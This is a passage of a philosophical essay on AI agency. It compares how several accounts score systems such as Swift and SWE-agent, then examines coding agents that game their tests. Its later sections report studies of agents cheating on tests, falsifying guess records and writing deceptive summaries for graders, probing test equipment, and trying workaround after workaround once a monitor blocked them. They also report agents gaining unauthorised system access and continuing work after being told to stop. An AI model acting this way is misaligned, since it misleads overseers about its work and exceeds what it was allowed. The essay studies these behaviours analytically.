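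Autonomy is harder to score. Dung says that ChatGPT acts only after somebody prompts it, whereas video-game systems behave continuously without prompting. But somebody has to launch Swift, much as somebody has to give SWE-agent a task, and both then continue without further instructions. Whether a system needs somebody to start it therefore seems a poor way to distinguish their autonomy.

Swift has the greater effect on the physical world, since it flies a real drone while SWE-agent edits files. But a repair to widely used software may matter more to people than flying a drone three times around a hangar, so physical effect may not be the right measure. Dung also accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, has diminished agency on this dimension. One could reply that she has lost power rather than agency, and the same reply would apply to a model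 without access to tools.

SWE-agent does better than Swift on planning because it can write down several steps and then carry them out. Of the two, only SWE-agent has much claim to act for reasons. Dung's conditions for belief require a system to be able to combine the same information with different motives. A coding agent could use the location of a file to repair it, delete it or tell the user about it, but Swift can use its gate coordinates for only one purpose. It is an open question whether SWE-agent can endorse or reject its reasons, or only write sentences that look like endorsement.

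On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Neither Swift nor SWE-agent meets this condition relative to the other, so there is no answer to which has more agency. This seems to be the right result, and scoring both systems on a single scale would have hidden it.

Dung's view still has a threshold, since something that lacks even minimal goal-directedness is not an agent. This excludes a table and a pocket calculator, but probably not a thermostat, which maintains a temperature despite disturbances. The question about history also arises in the planning dimension. Dung says that planning must be learned because agency requires flexibility, and that flexibility requires being *able* to learn. The frozen DQN has learned but can no longer learn, so it meets the first requirement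 but not the second. Profiles are better than verdicts for comparing systems, but the old disputes remain within the individual dimensions.

### One functional kind, or several

A working paper that its authors updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also describes agents by profiles. It lists seven capacities:

1. representing the environment, oneself and the available behaviours
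2. having goals
3. assigning expected values to behaviours
4. deciding between them
5. planning and monitoring oneself
6. learning when outcomes differ from expectations
7. doing all this more or less without outside control.

A sponge larva has a low profile. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up also has a low profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. A grain of sand in a current is not an agent, even if it happens to follow the same path as the larva.

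These capacities build on one another, unlike most of Dung's dimensions. A system can't assign expected values to its behaviours without representing the behaviours and having goals. Chai and Railton therefore say that the seven form a "functional kind", a set of capacities that work together to let a system pursue a goal over time.

*Agency as a functional kind* goes further and calls the one property it treats as essential, modelling the counterfactual outcomes of one's actions, "super-explanatory". The idea also appears in *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory* (Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau, 2020), which argues that kinds typically have such properties and that being super-explanatory is what makes them essential. For example, the number of protons in gold's atoms explains its colour, its density and much else, so that number, rather than the colour, is what makes something gold.

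Modelling outcomes could play a similar role in agency. A system that can predict the result of each option can choose among the options, put them in order, notice when a result differs from its prediction, and look for another way when the usual one fails. This would help explain why these abilities tend to occur together in people.

Machines often adjust and select their outputs without modelling the consequences. Swift, for example, compensates for gusts and produces one command out of many, apparently without modelling what any of them would lead to. A defender of the proposal can answer that Swift only resembles the real thing, as pyrite has the colour of gold without being gold. That answer is fair if modelling explains something that learned responses cannot. Sometimes it does, as when the planner adapted to the loss of the 10 points sooner than the Q-learner did.

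Researchers could test the proposal more widely by scoring a few hundred systems on Dung's dimensions. Dung holds that the dimensions other than goal-directedness are *conceptually* independent, but they may still go together in practice. If systems that model outcomes also scored high on most other dimensions, and losing that model damaged their other abilities, the case for a single kind would be much stronger. If the scores formed several clusters, which Chai and Railton think might correspond to different types of agent, there would be several kinds. Nobody seems to have done this, and the ten systems in the table are too few and too hand-picked to settle whether there is one kind or several.

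### Accounts that reserve agency for living things

A column for organism-based accounts would have "not met" in all ten rows. Wong traces these accounts to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose work on how organisms produce themselves inspired the view that life is the key to agency. In 2009, Barandiaran and two colleagues gave a more abstract version, in which an agent regulates its interactions with its environment by norms that come from "its own viability conditions".

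The abstract version does not mention metabolism. A machine might therefore qualify if it had to keep rebuilding itself and adjusted its behaviour to continue doing so, but none of the ten is close to meeting these conditions.

These accounts explain well why an organism's failures are failures *for it*, which feedback alone cannot explain. But they give a thermostat and SWE-agent the same verdict and place a bacterium above both. Dung objects that an account that rules out artificial agency completely cannot describe how artificial systems differ in ways relevant to agency. This makes such an account less useful for comparing machines, but it is not evidence that the account is false.

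### Testing structure and behaviour together

Philosophers of action usually ask which of a person's movements are actions, and they can assume that the person is an agent. Wong points out that with a machine, one first has to ask whether it can act at all. Requirements such as "a state of the agent" have therefore helped little in filling in the table.

Wong distinguishes an architectural approach from a behavioural one. The architectural approach starts with clear cases of agents, studies what inside them makes action possible, and looks for the same features in other systems. Its weakness is chauvinism, because a test modelled on human reason or a central nervous system may exclude a system that performs the same function in a more distributed way.

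The test in the behavioural approach is whether a system behaves as if it were acting, or whether one has to treat it as having beliefs and desires to make sense of what it does. Its weakness is that people see agency nearly everywhere. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people attribute agency even to moving geometric figures.

Wong's example is ChatGPT. In one experiment, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real people to be human 67 per cent of the time. Many researchers were still unconvinced that it was an agent, partly because it did poorly on puzzles that require abstraction, which seems to underlie good conversation in people. Wong also looked at how engineers had trained it and found that reinforcement learning gave some reason to credit it with goals of its own. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones are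 much better at such puzzles, so the earlier models' poor performance is now weaker evidence against agency. It still makes sense to break a general ability into parts and check each one.

A combined test of a coding agent could vary the circumstances of a repair to test the agent's behaviour, and alter its plan partway through to test its structure. Chai and Railton would also measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks, how well it copes as uncertainty accumulates over many steps, and how reliable the process behind a good result is. They consider combining such measures into one score a further challenge, and the example of Swift and SWE-agent suggests it may not be worth attempting.

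The two halves may conflict, as they do for Swift, which recovers well although nobody has found a plan in it. Wong thinks we would stop attributing agency to a system if it turned out to have no plausible structure behind its behaviour. This is surely right for a machine that plays back a recording of somebody else's flight, but it is less convincing for Swift, which has a structure that produces its corrections, though not one that looks like a plan. Before concluding that such a system does not steer, one should ask whether the task required the missing structure.

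### Facts or words

Wong reports that some sceptics think talk of AI systems doing things is just a manner of speaking, like saying that detergent cleans stains. If they are right, much of the table is about word use. One way to check is to describe a case without the word "agent" and see what people still disagree about.

People can still disagree about a good deal in SWE-agent's case, such as how long a written plan keeps affecting its commands. That question is factual, and experiments could settle it.

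There is much less to disagree about in the imitator's case. Everyone can agree about which moves it makes, how it learned them, and whether it contains estimates of reward. If a follower of Butlin and a follower of Wiener then argue about whether it is an agent, they probably mean different things by the word. They might still disagree about whether the imitator makes a mistake when it misses the ball. That disagreement is about where standards of success come from, so it isn't merely verbal, but no experiment on the imitator would settle it.

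Different starting points explain some of the disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still widely accept a close connection between intentional action and acting for reasons. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Theorists who start from a person's reasons and theorists who start from a paramecium may each be right about their own starting case.

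Dung describes two ways to read his account. On the pragmatic reading, a concept of agency only has to be useful, and different purposes may call for different parts of it. Someone worried that an AI system will gather resources against its users' interests needs to know about its planning and its effect on the world. Someone asking whether people owe the system anything may care more about whether it can endorse its own goals. On the metaphysical reading, there is a fact about what agency is, and an account's usefulness is evidence that it is true.

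The functional-kind proposal needs the metaphysical reading. If one property explains the rest, calling something an agent when it lacks that property is a mistake, like calling a whale a fish. But the systems in the table combine feedback, learning, selection and represented plans in so many different ways that they provide little evidence of such a property. Until there is better evidence, the pragmatic reading is easier to defend.

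## A coding agent that games its tests: whether agency changes how goals are read

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a function and supplies some tests. The agent tries several repairs, but each fails at least one test. It then changes the code so that every test passes, although the function still gives wrong answers, and reports that the job is done. The agent responded to its failures, chose among options and perhaps followed a written plan. That is some reason to think it guided the work, but its goal is less clear.

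### How often agents cheat

Gaming tests this way is a form of reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, uses that term when training leads a model to an unintended solution that earns a high reward. Many researchers now also use it for cheating by models that have finished training.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 per cent and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1 per cent, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6 per cent. According to Faisal, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 per cent of the time.

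These rates include more than test-gaming. Gray Swan also counts overstepping a boundary, as when an agent that had to free some shared storage deleted a file another team was using. Like an average success rate, the score also doesn't show how results vary between scenarios. A model that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest would score 8 per cent, but particular situations would seem to trigger its cheating.

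Other tests have found much more cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports a study in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges and audited every run. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent of the time without cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on security tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it.

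The tasks and models differ too much to compare these rates directly. Test gaming is also difficult to detect. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that both human inspectors and the language models that often replace them can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

Developers also have evidence from training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work on o3, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite two of the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its new models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. This is not a cheating rate, because a model can be aware of a grader without cheating. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 increasingly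 tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour.

### Four readings of the same run

The programmer's agent may have been aiming to pass the tests. It may have misread the instruction and thought passing them was all she wanted. It may have repeated a habit that training rewarded, or it may have a lasting aim of its own that passing the tests happened to serve. The run fits all four readings, but they lead to different predictions, roughly as follows, about what the agent would do if something changed.

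| Reading | Clarify the instruction | Announce a stricter check | Cancel the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at passing | Still cheats | Cheats only where the check would miss it | Stops |
| Misread the instruction | Stops cheating | Carries on as before | Stops |
| Repeats a habit | Changes little | Changes little | May carry on |
| Has a lasting aim | Depends on the aim | Cheats less if discovery would threaten the aim | Pursues the aim in other ways |

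Dreadnode first told the models to solve the challenges legitimately, and they kept cheating. It then used a stricter prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 per cent under ordinary instructions to 8.5 per cent under this prompt, and eight models still passed some challenges by cheating. Misreading the instructions therefore can't easily explain all of the cheating. It may not even explain the cheating that stopped, because the warning also gave a model that aimed at passing a reason not to cheat.

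*Why do models task game* describes experiments, mostly with the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, that changed the checks. In one task, the model had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. The experimenters switched off the automatic check for both requirements. The model had instructions to leave the work as a draft and undo its changes if it failed.

In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by spoiling the chart, noted that no check would catch this, and submitted the work as finished. The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from just before the decision. When they inserted a notice that the check was back on, the cheating disappeared. A notice that the check was still off had little effect, so being reminded of the check does not by itself explain the change. This is good evidence that, at least in that run, the model was aiming to get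 the work accepted.

Another run of the same task suggests the opposite. The model's timing tool had become unreliable and never showed a time below 150 milliseconds. The model estimated that the true figure was about 149 and submitted the work. When restarted from a point shortly before that decision, it submitted in 73 of 96 runs without a notice and in 55 of 57 with a notice that the check was back on. It behaved as though it believed it had succeeded, or at least did not mind finding out that it had failed. But the estimate was suspiciously convenient. A person whose mistakes are always in her own favour has not simply misunderstood, and the same may be true of the model.

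One model can game the same task for different reasons in different runs, so we can't tell from its overall cheating rate which reading of its goals is right for any particular run.

Habit is the simplest explanation, because it does not require the agent to represent what the tests are for. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that marks difficult tests to be skipped without reasoning about reward. A single fixed habit would not explain Dreadnode's results, because under the strictest prompt the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test equipment. But a model could have many habits, including copying.

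Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether 20,111 agents built on six models would copy a teammate's cheating. After seeing a cheat that a reviewer had accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". An agent that aimed only at acceptance would have little reason to do this, so some of the copying looks like imitation. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", however, so the outcome probably mattered as well.

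Habits and aims can also develop together. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained a version of the model gpt-oss-120b to game its tests. Højmark and colleagues then taught copies of this version opposite beliefs about which coding style the grader preferred. The copies differed by 86 percentage points in their use of the style, compared with 33 for copies of the original model. Training the model to cheat had apparently made it more responsive to what it believed a grader wanted. A second model with similar training changed much less.

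A goal that ends with the test can explain why an agent conceals its cheating, without any lasting aim. In *Why do models task game*, GPT-OSS-120B had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and it sometimes looked up the answer although the rules forbade this. When told in the prompt that a grader would read its record of guesses, it cheated in 45 of 94 runs and falsified the record in 26 of those. When it had to write a summary for the grader, 46 of the 50 summaries from cheating runs were deceptive. The record and the summary both counted towards the grade, so lying helped the model to pass. It cheated significantly less when told in the prompt that a grader would review every command, which also fits a goal that ends with the test.

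DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept trying to reach 150 milliseconds after the researchers told them that the chart project was over, that the system would delete all their work that night, and that nothing more was needed. Gemini did so even when the notice asked it to end the session. An agent that cared only about having its work accepted would have had nothing to gain by continuing. *Why do models task game* suggests that the models care about solving the problem for its own sake. They may equally have had a habit of working until they reached the target, which training could easily have strengthened if it rarely included cancelled tasks.

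The models' statements do not settle this question. In a programming puzzle with a faulty test, DeepSeek v4 Pro sometimes decided to be honest and then wrote that it wanted to pass. When the researchers made it continue without saying that it wanted to pass, the cheating rate fell by only about 5 percentage points, and the true effect may have been zero.

Evidence for a lasting aim would have to come from more than one task. For example, an agent might work towards the same further result in unrelated tasks, even when this lowered its test scores. These experiments did not test for such a pattern, so they neither establish a lasting aim nor rule one out.

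### What the word "agent" adds

In *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, Alex Turner compares calling a trained policy an agent to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal". Researchers were already calling policies agents by 1995, before anyone had trained the large networks that now raise the question, so the name cannot come from finding out how these networks work.

Turner asks which kinds of training are likely to make a given network design plan internally. He thinks people are tempted to answer "reinforcement learning" because the field calls its products agents, not because they have compared the methods. He would accept the word "agentic" for a policy that researchers had found to search ahead for ways to reach a goal it represents. He leans towards the view that reinforcement learning ties a model's existing abilities together into the pursuit of goals, but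 he objects to assuming this without checking.

When a coding agent games its tests, calling it an "agent" can make it seem more likely to have a lasting aim than the evidence supports. If a colleague cheats on a test, we expect him to remember it, protect his reputation and perhaps cheat again when more is at stake. Those expectations rest on what we know about people, but someone who hears that an "agent" cheated may apply them to the software without noticing.

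The opposing argument is that ascribing goals to these systems is often the best way to predict what they do. One reply to Turner makes this argument but adds that predicting a system's behaviour this way is very different from finding an agent's reasoning inside it. Dung's minimum standard for having goals also rests on their usefulness for prediction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, argue that agents built on language models behave predictably because of their architecture. Such agents store their goals in ordinary language, which people can read.

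GPT-OSS-120B's behaviour in another task supports the general argument. The model had to fix some type errors, which are mismatches between kinds of data, before it saved its work. It tried to bypass the check instead, and a monitor blocked it and told it to fix the errors. More often than not, it then tried another workaround. We can predict this by assuming that the model is trying to get its work accepted, whereas a list of habits would need a separate entry for each workaround. But the prompt gave it a different goal, which was to fix the errors properly. Knowing an agent's stated goal is less reassuring if the agent pursues another one.

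Both sides therefore seem partly right. A goal is a useful hypothesis about the agent's next few steps in a run, but Turner's warning applies when someone assumes, without further evidence, that the agent has the same goal in other tasks.

Dung suggests, more speculatively, that his account of agency may help to explain when AI systems would seek power. Planning is a natural link between agency and power-seeking. Money, access to computers and continued operation are useful for many goals, so a system that plans far ahead may have reason to secure them whatever its final goal is. An agent whose goal is met once a repair is done has less reason to, because it will have no use for the power afterwards.

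But the agent may still overstep to finish the repair. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to weak operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". If that diagnosis is correct, an agent can be dangerous without having a lasting goal.

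### From control to a lasting goal

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. It may be, but for that to be true, the tendency to cheat only has to carry over from one setting to another, which is a weaker claim than that the agent has a lasting goal. An agent's control over a plan shows at most that it had a goal for that task, and the goal could have been brief, easily outweighed or given to it by someone else.

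Suppose the agent games its tests in 100 separate runs. Its weights contain a lasting tendency to do so, but each run may have had only its own short-lived goal. Similarly, a man who cheats at every card game need not have a plan that connects the games. Trade-offs between runs would be better evidence of a goal that spans them, for example if the agent accepted a failed test today to keep a permission it could use tomorrow. An agent that starts each run with no record of the others would have great difficulty pursuing such a goal.

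An agent's goals may not last even through one run. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) cites a technical report on evaluating this "goal drift" (Arike et al., 2025) and Vending-Bench, a test in which agents fail to behave consistently over long periods. The run in which DeepSeek v4 Pro spoiled the chart looks like an example of drift. At step 27, the model considered changing the chart's appearance and decided against it. It rejected the idea again at step 63, later undid two changes that had altered the chart, and at step 102 discarded all its work and started again. At step 112, it wrote that it had spent too much time on the problem and chose the shortcut it had rejected.

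One could say that the agent's goal changed from making a faster chart that looked the same to making any chart that would be accepted, or that it wanted acceptance throughout and preferred to earn it honestly while that still seemed possible. Researchers could test between these descriptions by offering the shortcut at different points, including near the start with a notice that no honest solution exists. If the agent took the shortcut immediately when it was offered early, then the long struggle did not create the goal of acceptance.

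Measurements of drift need similar care. Suppose 95 of an agent's first 100 actions serve its assigned goal, but only 60 of its last 100 do. The agent has acquired a new goal only if the other 40 actions work toward a common outcome. If they are scattered, it has probably lost track of what it was doing. An agent that keeps to its goal may do so only because the instruction usually stays in the text the model reads. Deleting the instruction halfway through would show how much the agent's persistence depended on it.

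What agents have recently seen can also change how they behave on the next task. Vaid gave agents a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. The tendency carried over to a new task, but it came from a few lines of text and might disappear as easily.

A goal's strength is separate from how long it lasts. In the puzzle with the faulty test, giving the model a way to ask the user a question cut the cheating rate from 12.2 to 0.4 per cent. The goal of passing was strong enough for the model to cheat when it had no honest option, but rarely strong enough when it could ask. In another version of the secret-number game, where the models raced a human opponent, most cheated far less. Perhaps avoiding harm to a person outweighed passing, or perhaps the odd set-up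 made the models suspect a test. A few models did not cheat much less, so models that cheat when the stakes are low may still cheat when somebody would be hurt.

The agent's goal comes from the task the user wrote and what the developer chose to reward, and perhaps also from the training text. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training on documents that discussed cheating without demonstrating it could make a model more or less likely to cheat. A goal that comes from outside can still be the system's own, since people also get many of their goals from parents and teachers. But the source affects how the goal can be removed. A new prompt may be enough if the goal came from the old one, whereas a goal that training put into the weights may return in every run until engineers retrain the model.

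### Measuring agency for regulation

Boddy and Joseph propose that regulators measure agency directly, separately from intelligence. They suggest three dimensions as a starting point:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, whatever each task requires.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking a person.
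- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its methods when they fail.

They would train probes to read each dimension of agency from a model's internal activity. Someone would set a target for the dimension between −1 and 1, and a controller would add more or less of a certain pattern to the activity until the probe's reading matched the target. Regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries and impose an absolute ceiling. Insurers could charge more for systems with higher scores. An agent that helps run a power grid might need high persistence but low independence and rigidity.

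Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the proposal, and the probes may be its weakest part. A controller keeps its reading at the set value even if the reading is wrong, as the torpedo with a faulty hydrophone kept its target to one side. A probe for persistence might instead respond to long tasks or confident language, and the controller would then adjust the wrong thing. Another reason for caution is that Okcu and colleagues could not change the grid-world model's moves by adding a pattern to its activity.

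Agency may also be hard to separate from intelligence. An agent that gives up because it cannot think of another method will score low on persistence, although it may only lack ability. Conversely, SWE-agent scrolled through a file until its budget ran out without changing its method, so a full score for persistence would be misleading.

The three scores also don't measure what a system's goal is. The programmer's agent was highly persistent if its goal was to pass the tests, but it gave up if its goal was to write a working function. Preference rigidity comes closest to measuring a lasting aim, but an agent that always writes tidy code would also score well on it. An insurer could therefore find identical scores for an agent that keeps working until the software is repaired and one that keeps looking for a way past the checks.
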